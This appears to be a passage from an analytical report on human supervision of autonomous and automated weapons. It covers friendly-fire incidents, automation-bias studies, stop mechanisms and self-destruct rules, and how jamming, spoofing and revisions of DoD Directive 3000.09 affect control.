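The cease-fire procedure also failed, because the people who knew about the mistake could not get it carried out in time. Air Force Times reports that the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified a cruise missile, and that a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain ordered anyone to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people did call for a cease-fire, but that others ignored or did not hear them.

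Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentator's blog post, also claims that a Gettysburg operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. If investigators confirmed this, it would matter a great deal for interface design. A spoken warning might have reached the captain, but the button would have given the operator the impression that he had already warned everyone.

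U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of integrated training, of cohesion in the group, and of "forceful backup" (the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up) aboard the cruiser Gettysburg. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Individual certification cannot make up for so little time together, because sailors who know their own consoles may still not know what the carrier's staff will tell them or how quickly.

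The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. However, Navy officers told The War Zone that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on his ship, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown.

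In March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes an American military statement that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles after the jets appeared on local radar. If so, a pilot made the final mistake, but without published findings it is unclear whether a display or an automated label misled him.

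### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The Tornado shootdown, often cited as an example, fits this definition only loosely because the crew had little contrary evidence to ignore. They checked the classification with an IFF query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm it. The Army had also taught them to trust the system.

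Experiments make the bias easier to isolate because researchers know when the machine's advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Michael Horowitz is the official who presented the 2023 directive. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by looking at its wing taper, wing tips and tail.

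After five practice rounds with feedback, participants classified ten aircraft. They had either ten or seven seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their original answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether it was right.

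People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most background. A short introductory course could therefore move operators from excessive caution to excessive trust. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected reliance.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

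| | West Point cadets | Matched members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice (main comparison) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

Kahn and colleagues give two different sets of switching rates, but in both the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The cadets were also more sensitive to how much testing the adviser had supposedly undergone. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in algorithms is better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it.

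The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the cadets may have switched less because they were better at recognising the aircraft, whatever they thought of AI. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has more reason to listen to a supposedly well-tested adviser than someone who is usually right. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias because it includes people who correctly changed a wrong answer.

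The two surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The results give only weak evidence that people defer to machines more than to other people. In the matched public sample, participants switched 12.1 percent of the time after advice from an algorithm and 11.1 percent after advice from a human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

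The study is still useful because few other studies have tested future officers on a military task, but it does not reproduce the conditions of an air-defence crew. The cadets made ten quick decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Nobody would die if they were wrong, and they did not have to stay alert through an uneventful night watch.

### Long watches and lost skills

People are poor at watching for rare events. Psychologists, prompted by wartime research on radar operators, found that people begin to miss more signals within about half an hour. A supervisor of a reliable weapon has this kind of job, since nearly everything the machine does is correct and needs no response.

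Patriot crews in 2003 faced an extreme version of this. Up to 62 American and allied batteries took part in the campaign. Even if a different battery had engaged each of the nine ballistic missiles, 53 batteries would have gone the whole month without engaging a missile. Their crews still had to be ready to fire within about a minute, while almost everything in the sky was friendly.

Improving a machine's accuracy can weaken the human check on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes may still fall as the machine improves, but a designer cannot assume that the operator will catch the same share of the remaining errors as before.

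Operators who let the computer classify every aircraft also lose skill because they get little practice, and the cases the computer gets wrong are likely to be difficult ones. If the difference between the cadets and the public came from their skill at the task, this loss would also make operators more dependent on advice. Regular manual practice helps, and so do drills that include false alarms, which the Patriot training had neglected.

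Besides boring operators, automation can give one person too much to supervise. Kahn and colleagues report that the Maven Smart System, American software that helps staff identify targets, allowed about 20 people in an Army corps to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for roughly a hundred times as much of it.

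AI decision-support systems may fall outside the directive and its interface requirements. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12, 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and by recommendations from AI decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026).

### When supervision asks too much

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes. The friendly-fire inquiries partly support this. After the Tornado shootdown, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a radio check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off. A working encrypted transponder would have prevented the misclassification, so these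 measures might well have saved the crew. On Gettysburg, a prominent warning that IFF was down would have given the captain a reason to distrust the "unknown" label.

These remedies work by giving people information they lacked. An operator can correct a machine only if she has enough time and either has evidence the machine did not use or can interpret the same evidence better. If she has only a symbol to go on and a minute to decide, her approval adds very little, however well trained she is.

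More operator involvement can also let real missiles through. Suppose a computer mislabels one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 friendly sorties, it would produce about four false labels. Suppose the enemy also fires nine missiles in that time. If an operator rejects half of the false labels, she saves about two aircraft. If her caution also makes her too slow to stop one real missile in ten, about one missile gets through. Many commanders would accept that trade, depending on what the missile might hit.

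In a heavy attack, with 100 missiles and only 1,000 friendly sorties, the same operator would save an aircraft in about one attack out of 20 and let ten missiles through each time. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why the Defense Science Board could regard a largely automatic system as necessary in one kind of war and dangerous in another. A clearer screen or a more attentive operator would not remove the conflict between stopping missiles and protecting friendly aircraft.

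A commander could choose the automatic setting for a missile barrage and the cautious one when many friendly aircraft are in the air, which works if the two situations occur at different times. The panel expected future wars to involve missile and air defence simultaneously, so the crew would have to identify aircraft carefully while firing at missiles almost immediately. In those conditions, some supervision tasks are probably beyond human ability, at least for a crew that depends on the same sensors as the computer.

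Commanders can make the operator's job easier before the attack begins. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British investigators wanted classification criteria that matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. Both measures would reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear on the screen as missiles. They require planners to know where their own aircraft will fly and what the enemy will fire, but planners have hours or days to find out, far longer than the minute the Patriot crew had.

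## Malfunction and the means to stop an engagement

Clear displays and trained crews prevent some mistakes, but a weapon can still malfunction. The damage then depends on how long it keeps attacking, how quickly it attacks and how far it can travel. Directive 3000.09 requires limits on every engagement and requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to stop an engagement.

### Limits on time and area

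In 2012 the Department of Defense required weapons to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do so had to end the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. In 2023 the department extended the rule to cover geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints, and changed "seek" to "obtain".

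Under the older rule, a drone that strayed 50 kilometres off course could still finish on time. The rule also required a weapon only to "seek" input, so a manufacturer could argue that sending a request was enough, even if nobody answered. A weapon that must "obtain" input has to wait for a reply.

The 2023 directive also loosened the standard for testing, training and doctrine. Under the 2012 directive, these were meant to "ensure" that weapons kept to their limits, but now they are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The new wording is more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

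A weapon needs only a working clock to obey a time limit, but an area limit also depends on navigation. A munition that miscalculates its position by ten kilometres will search the wrong place without detecting the violation. If one computer both identifies targets and enforces the limits, a single crash may disable both functions. A separate timer that disarms the warhead would still work after such a crash, but the directive leaves that choice to engineers and to the safety standards it cites.

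The limits on time and area cannot prevent a weapon from striking the wrong target within them. The directive also does not define what a weapon must physically do to "terminate" an engagement. A reusable drone can return to base, but a missile in flight has to come down somewhere, so its designers must decide whether it disarms itself, dives into open ground or explodes in the air.

### Stopping a supervised weapon in time

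A stop button on a supervised weapon does not satisfy the directive if the operator can only press it after "unacceptable levels of damage" have occurred. The directive does not define "unacceptable", but the number of attacks a faulty weapon can make before it stops is easy to estimate:

attacks before the stop = attacks per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to act)

The figures in this table are hypothetical. They assume that the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets at a steady rate and that the operator learns of the fault only after it begins.

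| Weapon | Time between attacks | Notice | Decide | Act | Attacks before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone on patrol | 5 minutes | 120 s | 60 s | 20 s | 0.7 |
| Air-defence missile battery | 10 s | 20 s | 15 s | 5 s | 4 |
| Automatic gun on a ship | 2 s | 20 s | 15 s | 5 s | 20 |

The drone's operator is the slowest of the three but has the most control, because the drone attacks rarely. Even if an alarm cut the time to notice a malfunction from 20 seconds to 5, the gun would still make 12 or 13 attacks before its operator stopped it. If commanders cannot accept the loss of even one friendly aircraft, the operator has to step in before the first shot. That is possible only if the weapon displays its chosen target early enough for someone to veto it.

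Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls the harm a system can do before anyone corrects it its "damage potential". In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) says this depends partly on the weapon's ammunition, its range and the kind of target it attacks. He compares the supervisor of a very fast system to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at motorway speed, whose steering wheel and brake provide only an "illusion of control".

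Noticing a fault may take much longer than the table assumes. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, automatic safety systems and operators reacted within 13 seconds. But as Scharre recounts, the operators took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. A gunner's task is easier in that she can stop a gun without knowing what is wrong with it, but she still has to realise that its targets are friendly. Ordering a cease-fire aboard Gettysburg in 2024 took almost five minutes, during which a weapon attacking on its own every ten seconds would have made about 30 attacks.

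The operator also needs a control that still works when the weapon malfunctions. Defense One (2015) notes that Patriot crews had physical access to their weapons after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 and could disable them by hand. A software "kill switch" works only if the communications link is intact and the weapon still responds to commands. For a gun on a ship, a switch that cuts power to the firing circuit needs neither. If nobody can reach the weapon, the operator has to rely on limits set before launch.

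Designers can also cap the number of attacks directly. If the hypothetical gun paused after every three targets until the operator renewed its permission, a fault could cause at most three wrong attacks, however slowly the operator reacted. Stock exchanges use similar "circuit breakers", which regulators introduced after automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 10 percent in the Dow Jones index within minutes in May 2010. Scharre notes that more than 1,000 of these breakers tripped on one day in August 2015. An unnecessary pause means some missed business for traders, but a ship could be lost if its defences paused during a missile attack.

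The 2023 directive has a broader requirement for AI in weapons, supervised or not. The Pentagon must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It is hard to see how this could apply to a munition already in flight without a data link, unless the Pentagon counts halting further launches of that munition as deactivating the system.

### The South African gun accident

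On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, a training centre in the Northern Cape. According to defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota's account to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood 20 metres apart, facing the same way, to fire live ammunition at ground targets. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the line of guns.

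The Lohatla accident is better evidence about stopping a malfunctioning weapon than about autonomy. People often cite it as a case of a robotic weapon firing on its own side, but on Lekota's account the gun was not choosing targets. The crews had set the guns to manual, which meant aiming each one and then clamping the barrels in position. The guns' electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within preset safety boundaries, was not in use.

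Lekota put the burst at 15 to 20 shots in under a second. No supervisor could have noticed the movement, decided to intervene and reached a switch in that time. Other accounts give different figures. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), reporting what members of parliament heard four days later, gave the length as one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that Lekota told parliament the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

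The first press reports described a much worse incident. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed a story that an officer had tried in vain to stop the swinging gun, which emptied two 250-round magazines. The magazine size is hard to reconcile with the minister's statement, which said each magazine held 137 rounds.

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports the board's finding that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. The board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure. The board recommended a redesign and new trials before the army accepted the guns again.

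The main dispute is about why the broken part led to deaths. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police both ruled out negligence and a software fault. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence. He said the information he had suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops. These mechanical barriers would have kept the gun from turning outside a set arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic power. If he was right, a simple limit on where the gun could turn could have prevented the deaths, whatever had broken inside it.

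The government did not publish the board's report, so outsiders could not check either version against the full findings. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. In a statement carried by Politicsweb, *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, the opposition party Freedom Front Plus demanded its release and asked about the static safety pins that should have restricted the gun's firing area.

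The sheared pins also show that a successful firing may reveal little about a defect. About a fifth of the army's guns had them, yet two days before the accident another battery had completed the same exercise, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of its eight guns. According to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, the army responded to the deaths by suspending firing of all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause. An army can easily do this during training, but in a war it might have no other air defence.

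### One fault in many weapons

Scharre's main worry about autonomous weapons is that a whole force could make the same mistake at once, because identical weapons share the same software flaws. He cites eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down at almost the same moment because of an unforeseen problem with crossing the International Date Line.

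People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. Identical weapons can share a fault, so they can cause a much larger failure even if they are more reliable on average. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 operators each have a 1 percent chance of attacking a friendly unit during a campaign, and their errors are independent. On average there will be one such attack per campaign, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 identical weapons have a 0.5 percent chance of sharing a fault that makes every one of them attack a friendly unit. The average is only half an attack per campaign, but in one campaign in 200, all 100 weapons will attack friendly units.

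Human approval reduces this danger because it forces a pause between attacks. Scharre compares weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen, while the Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the sensor begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, each weapon can hit only one wrong target, but Harpy has far more opportunity to find one. Users can stop launching Harpy drones but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

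A reusable drone that attacked radars by itself could be worse, because it would carry several missiles. If 50 were in the air with four missiles each, a shared fault could cause up to 200 wrong attacks. If operators had to approve each strike, they would probably stop approving them after the first few mistakes.

Scharre supports this argument with the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from cases such as Three Mile Island. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The resulting accidents may be rare, but some will happen over enough years of use. War adds an enemy who is looking for these faults and has good reason to trigger any it finds in as many weapons as possible.

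The Patriot shootdowns only partly support Scharre's case for people as a fail-safe. He argues that operators kept a few mistakes from turning into mass friendly fire, which is plausible given how many coalition aircraft were flying. But the second shootdown came 11 days after the first, so crews who could halt the system had still not corrected everything that could go wrong with it. Scharre thinks the two had different causes, and that it is entirely possible the conditions behind the first would have recurred if nobody had been able to stop the batteries.

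Defenders of existing practice think testing and limits can contain the risk. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, describes the safety reviews that American weapons must pass before full engineering development and calls for more simulation, experiments and rigorous trials. Yet Hall concedes that operational risk grows with a system's complexity and that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how such a system will perform against an adaptive enemy.

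*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American military research organisation CNA, instead judges the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from the commonly discussed dangers to be low, because armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process. Planners, intelligence officers and commanders make decisions before a weapon is near a target. CNA (2018) adds that requiring a person to approve each shot does not remove error, since friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. In Afghanistan, moving some decisions to an earlier stage of planning worked better.

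That figure is a good reason not to idealise human operators, but it does not refute Scharre's argument. He accepts that people make mistakes, and may even make more of them than machines do. He is concerned with how many weapons repeat a mistake before someone stops them. CNA's argument about the wider process is a better reply, because planners can limit the effects of a shared fault without knowing what it is. They can give each weapon a small area and little ammunition, or launch five weapons and check the results before launching the other 45.

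Discipline can also greatly reduce accidents. Scharre describes the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which sets strict standards for the design, materials and testing of submarines. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began, and as of 2003 it had never lost one certified under it. But Scharre considers it effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon to such standards across many countries and branches of their armed forces.

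The good record of older autonomous weapons may also be a poor guide to newer ones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that earlier systems operated within tighter bounds and that the urgent problem is the use of modern AI in a much wider range of situations. A gun that only shoots at fast objects approaching a ship has fewer ways to go wrong than a drone that searches a city for vehicles. Armed forces have reason to be careful, because their own troops are often the closest potential victims. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that the risk of friendly fire at machine speed gives them an incentive to keep people involved in the decision.

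### Treaties on weapons that must become harmless

Long before computers, governments had to deal with weapons that could attack the wrong victim after their users lost control of them. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

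Each of these rules ties the safeguard to an event that a simple mechanism can detect. A broken cable can trip a switch, and a torpedo that has run its full distance has presumably missed, so neither mechanism needs to recognise a fishing boat. A loitering munition that disarms itself when its search time runs out would follow the same principle.

The 1907 convention contains no failure rate. A later treaty does. In 1996, states amended the CCW's protocol on mines and set figures for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. The same figures apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside fenced, marked and monitored areas. Manufacturers must design the mines to meet two limits:

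- no more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days
- no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days

The second limit depends on a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery runs out for good and leaves the mine unable to work. Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines. Up to 100 may remain after 30 days, and at most one of these may still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup must therefore disable at least 99 of the 100 mines left over:

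0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A backup that was only as reliable as the self-destruct mechanism would leave ten working mines out of 1,000, ten times the permitted number. This calculation assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. A shared defect, such as a bad batch of timing circuits, could make the combined failure rate much higher. The battery is a clever choice because if it dies too early, the mine cannot detonate under someone's foot, even though it may not self-destruct.

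The directive sets no comparable figures for the weapons it covers. The mine protocol shows that governments can agree on a number, and self-destruction has come up again in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. But the time limits would have to be much shorter, because a radar-hunting drone permitted to search for 40 minutes could do all its damage on the first day, long before a 30-day deadline.

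### How self-destruction can go wrong

A self-destruct device is a small explosive system, and it can fail for the same reasons as the rest of the weapon. Rough handling, a hard landing or a faulty fuze may stop it from working. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, deminers found many unexploded M85 submunitions, which are bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism. Field estimates put their failure rate at around 10 percent, while earlier tests had suggested about 1 percent.

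A self-destruct device that works as intended can also hurt people. A mine that explodes on its twentieth day kills anyone beside it without warning. A drone that destroys itself over a town drops fragments on the people below, even if its last target was an empty field ten kilometres away. The device could also detonate early and kill the crew preparing the weapon for launch.

Disarming the warhead avoids the explosion but leaves the explosive on the ground. Deminers cannot tell from the outside whether a mine's battery is dead, so they have to treat every leftover mine in the example (up to 100) as dangerous, although at most one should still work. A drone that disarms itself in the air still has to land or crash, and an enemy who recovers it intact may be able to study its software or reuse its explosive. Designers who want to keep the drone's technology secret therefore have a reason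 to prefer the explosion, even where disarming would be safer for the people below.

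## Lost, jammed or hijacked communications

A remotely operated drone normally receives commands from its operator and sends back video and status reports. If the video fails, the operator can still send commands but cannot see what the drone is about to hit. If the commands stop getting through, the operator may see the drone approach the wrong vehicle and be unable to stop it. The link can also slow down without failing. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about 56 metres during a two-second delay, so the operator is looking at a place it has already left.

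### Why links fail near the target

Radio signals in open air weaken roughly with the square of distance. Whether a jammer drowns out the operator therefore depends on how far each of them is from the drone:

jammer's signal ÷ operator's signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a drone flies towards an enemy howitzer 10 kilometres from the drone's operator. Beside the howitzer is a jammer with one-hundredth of the operator's transmitting power. Halfway there, the operator's signal at the drone is still 100 times stronger than the jammer's. About 900 metres from the howitzer the two signals are equally strong, and at 100 metres the jammer's is 98 times stronger.

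Real radios tolerate some jamming, while hills and buildings weaken the operator's signal further. Even so, if the jammer is at the target, the operator is likely to lose contact with the drone near the end of its flight, in this case during the last half-minute, when she would have the clearest view of what it was about to hit.

### The 2012 rule

In 2012 the Department of Defense required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, if communications failed or degraded, attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". Under this rule, the drone in the example could finish its attack on the howitzer, which the operator had already selected, but could not switch to a truck parked nearby. The rule did not require the drone to turn back or wait.

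The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, such as a radar-hunting weapon that never had a communications link. It appeared in a paragraph listing weapons that did not need senior approval, and other weapons could still go ahead if three top officials approved them. On a plain reading, a drone that chose new targets when jammed was not forbidden, but its developers needed that approval first. The Department of Defense kept the rule when it amended the directive in May 2017.

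### What the 2023 directive still covers

The 2023 directive has no clause on lost communications, but the wording of one exemption keeps much of the old rule. The Department of Defense excuses a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone programmed to look for new targets when its link drops has such a mode, so it is not exempt. In his commentary on the directive, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) notes that this wording is new and makes clear that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review.

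The difference is the word "intended". Suppose smoke hides the howitzer and the jammed drone locks on to a tractor of about the same size. Because its designers never meant it to choose a new target, the drone may still count as a semi-autonomous weapon, one that failed. Under the 2012 rule, a tester who cut the link and saw this happen could report that the design violated a specific requirement.

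The 2023 directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, so designers have to minimise the harm these could cause, but only to "acceptable levels". This replaces a fixed rule about lost links with a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

The limits on time and area give firmer protection, because a drone without a link cannot receive further input and must stop when it reaches them. But they would not prevent an attack on the tractor if the tractor was inside the permitted area and the drone still had time left.

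These limits could also disappear in the rewrite that the president ordered in June 2026. Without them, little in the directive would apply specifically to a drone out of contact. In a letter to Hegseth that month, Gallego (2026) wrote that the current procedures ensure, among other things, geographic limits and the ability to terminate. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment.

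The 2012 clause also specified an "authorized" operator. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers only to an operator, which the glossary defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Taken literally, that includes someone who has hijacked it, a reading the old clause ruled out. Reviewers are unlikely to accept that reading, because other provisions require protection against unauthorised parties.

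The 2012 exemption for operator-supervised weapons covered only the defence of crewed platforms and bases. Scharre reads this as requiring people to be located with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons networked from elsewhere and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. If nobody is close enough to reach the weapon, the operator may be able to stop it only through the communications link.

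By definition, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement even when the weapon has failed, and the causes of failure include degraded communications. Together, these definitions seem to require either a backup link or a weapon that stops attacking when it loses contact. Stating this explicitly would be better than leaving engineers to infer it from two glossary entries.

Officials gave general reasons for the 2023 revision. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said a ten-year deadline had determined the timing. In the Pentagon article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone wrote that the core of the policy was unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment.

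Scharre does not mention the deletion in his commentary, which covers only the changes he considered most significant. He says the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is unchanged in substance. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to several other deletions but not to this one. The drafters probably thought the definition and the new exemption wording made the clause redundant. That is reasonable as far as deciding who has to approve the weapon, but the clause also specified a behaviour for engineers to prevent.

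### Five responses on one sortie

Suppose the howitzer stands beside a farmhouse, and the drone loses its command link 900 metres away with 20 minutes of battery left. Its designers have to decide in advance what it will do in this situation.

| Response | Risk to bystanders | Risk to friendly forces | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | Low, unless it crashes on the way | An armed drone flies back towards them and may reveal their position | The howitzer survives, but the drone can fly again |
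| Loiter until the link returns | Low until the battery runs down | Low while it stays over enemy territory | The attack can resume if the howitzer has not moved |
| Abort and crash | Depends on where it comes down | Low over enemy territory | The howitzer survives and the drone is lost |
| Continue to the howitzer | Anyone who has come near it since the operator last looked | Any troops who have just reached it | The best chance of destroying the howitzer |
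| Choose a new target | Anyone near an object the software accepts | Any friendly vehicle that resembles an enemy one | May destroy something, though perhaps nothing the commander wanted to hit |

If the drone returns when it loses contact, the enemy can protect the howitzer with a cheap jammer. The drone also has to find its way back, which is difficult if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too. Aborting has the same weakness and also loses a drone each time.

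Loitering works better if the drone first backs away. Two kilometres from the howitzer, the operator's signal is again about six times stronger than the jammer's. The drone could send a new picture from there, and the operator could look at the farmyard again and decide whether to go ahead before the link fails again on the next approach.

If the drone continues, what it hits depends on how it stores the target. A drone that stores only coordinates will hit the same spot even if the howitzer has left and a tractor has taken its place. A drone that tracks the howitzer by camera can follow it but may lose it behind trees. In the 33 seconds left, someone could walk about 45 metres, enough to get from the farmhouse to the howitzer. An artillery shell fired from ten kilometres away also takes roughly half a minute to land, and nobody can recall it either. By comparison, continuing to a stationary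 target that a person has just checked is not an unusual risk in war.

A drone that continues its attack after losing contact with its operator may end up choosing a new target. If it loses sight of a howitzer and then finds a similar one 200 metres away, that may be the same gun or a different one. A swarm sent to attack a tank formation poses the same problem if the formation has since scattered. Just Security suggests that searching for individual tanks would break the chain of human judgment. If the swarm then made an unlawful strike, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

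Designers could limit reacquisition, for example by letting the drone resume tracking only within five seconds of losing the howitzer and within 50 metres of its last detected position. Neither version of the directive contains such a limit. Without one, a manufacturer could describe almost any search as an attempt to find the original target again.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Drones in the war in Ukraine already have onboard guidance for flying without a link. The Spiderweb drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could fly on and detonate by themselves after losing the signal, according to Just Security, but operators still selected the target groups. The software took over the part of the flight where the link was most likely to fail. This arrangement is close to what the 2012 rule allowed, although the rule never applied to Ukraine.

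Russia's V2U would go much further if, as Ukrainian intelligence says, it selects its own targets. Evidence that it can fly without radio control does not prove this, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could do the same. Investigators would need its software, or reliable evidence that it had attacked something nobody had chosen.

Manufacturers' descriptions need similar caution. Just Security warns that defence contractors will often use whatever terms win contracts. Anduril describes its software as coordinating "teams of low-cost autonomous systems" under one operator, but this does not show how the drones perform under jamming. A company can also have reasons to play autonomy down, so STM's denial that its Kargu-2 acted autonomously in Libya does not settle whether it did. Neither company's description includes how often the drone hits the wrong target after the link fails, which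 is the figure that would matter most to a commander.

### Spoofing and takeover

Jamming only blocks a drone's signals, but false signals may let an enemy steer it. Forged commands could redirect the drone or make it abandon an attack. False navigation signals could make it miscalculate its position, so that it might fly five kilometres outside its permitted area while its computer shows it still inside.

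Encryption hides a message, but to reject forged commands the drone must also verify who sent them. In a common method, the control station and the drone share a secret key. The station uses the key to compute a short code from each command and a running counter, then sends the code with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ or if the counter is no higher than the last one it accepted. The counter prevents an enemy from recording a genuine command and replaying it later.

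This method cannot prevent jamming, and it fails if the enemy obtains the key. Someone who recovers a crashed drone may be able to read the key from its memory. Anti-tamper mechanisms reduce that risk, for example by erasing the key when someone opens the casing. Giving each drone its own key is safer than sharing one across a fleet, because one captured drone can then expose them all.

A drone's response to a lost link can also help an attacker. An enemy who knows that the drone returns home when jammed can jam its command link and then send it false positions so that it flies somewhere else. Designers want the stop command to get through even a very poor link, which favours a short, simple signal, but a simple signal may be easier to forge. An enemy who could forge it could switch off a ship's defences during an attack.

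In 2012 the Department of Defense required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version of the policy dropped that phrase. According to Human Rights Watch, an unnamed Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the department had removed it "for technical accuracy" and because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment".

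The deletion matters less for hijacking than it first appears, because the Department of Defense still requires safeguards that reflect the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Interference is arguably broader than loss of control. If an enemy feeds false positions to a drone, the drone can attack the wrong place even if the operator's command link still works and nobody else has taken control.

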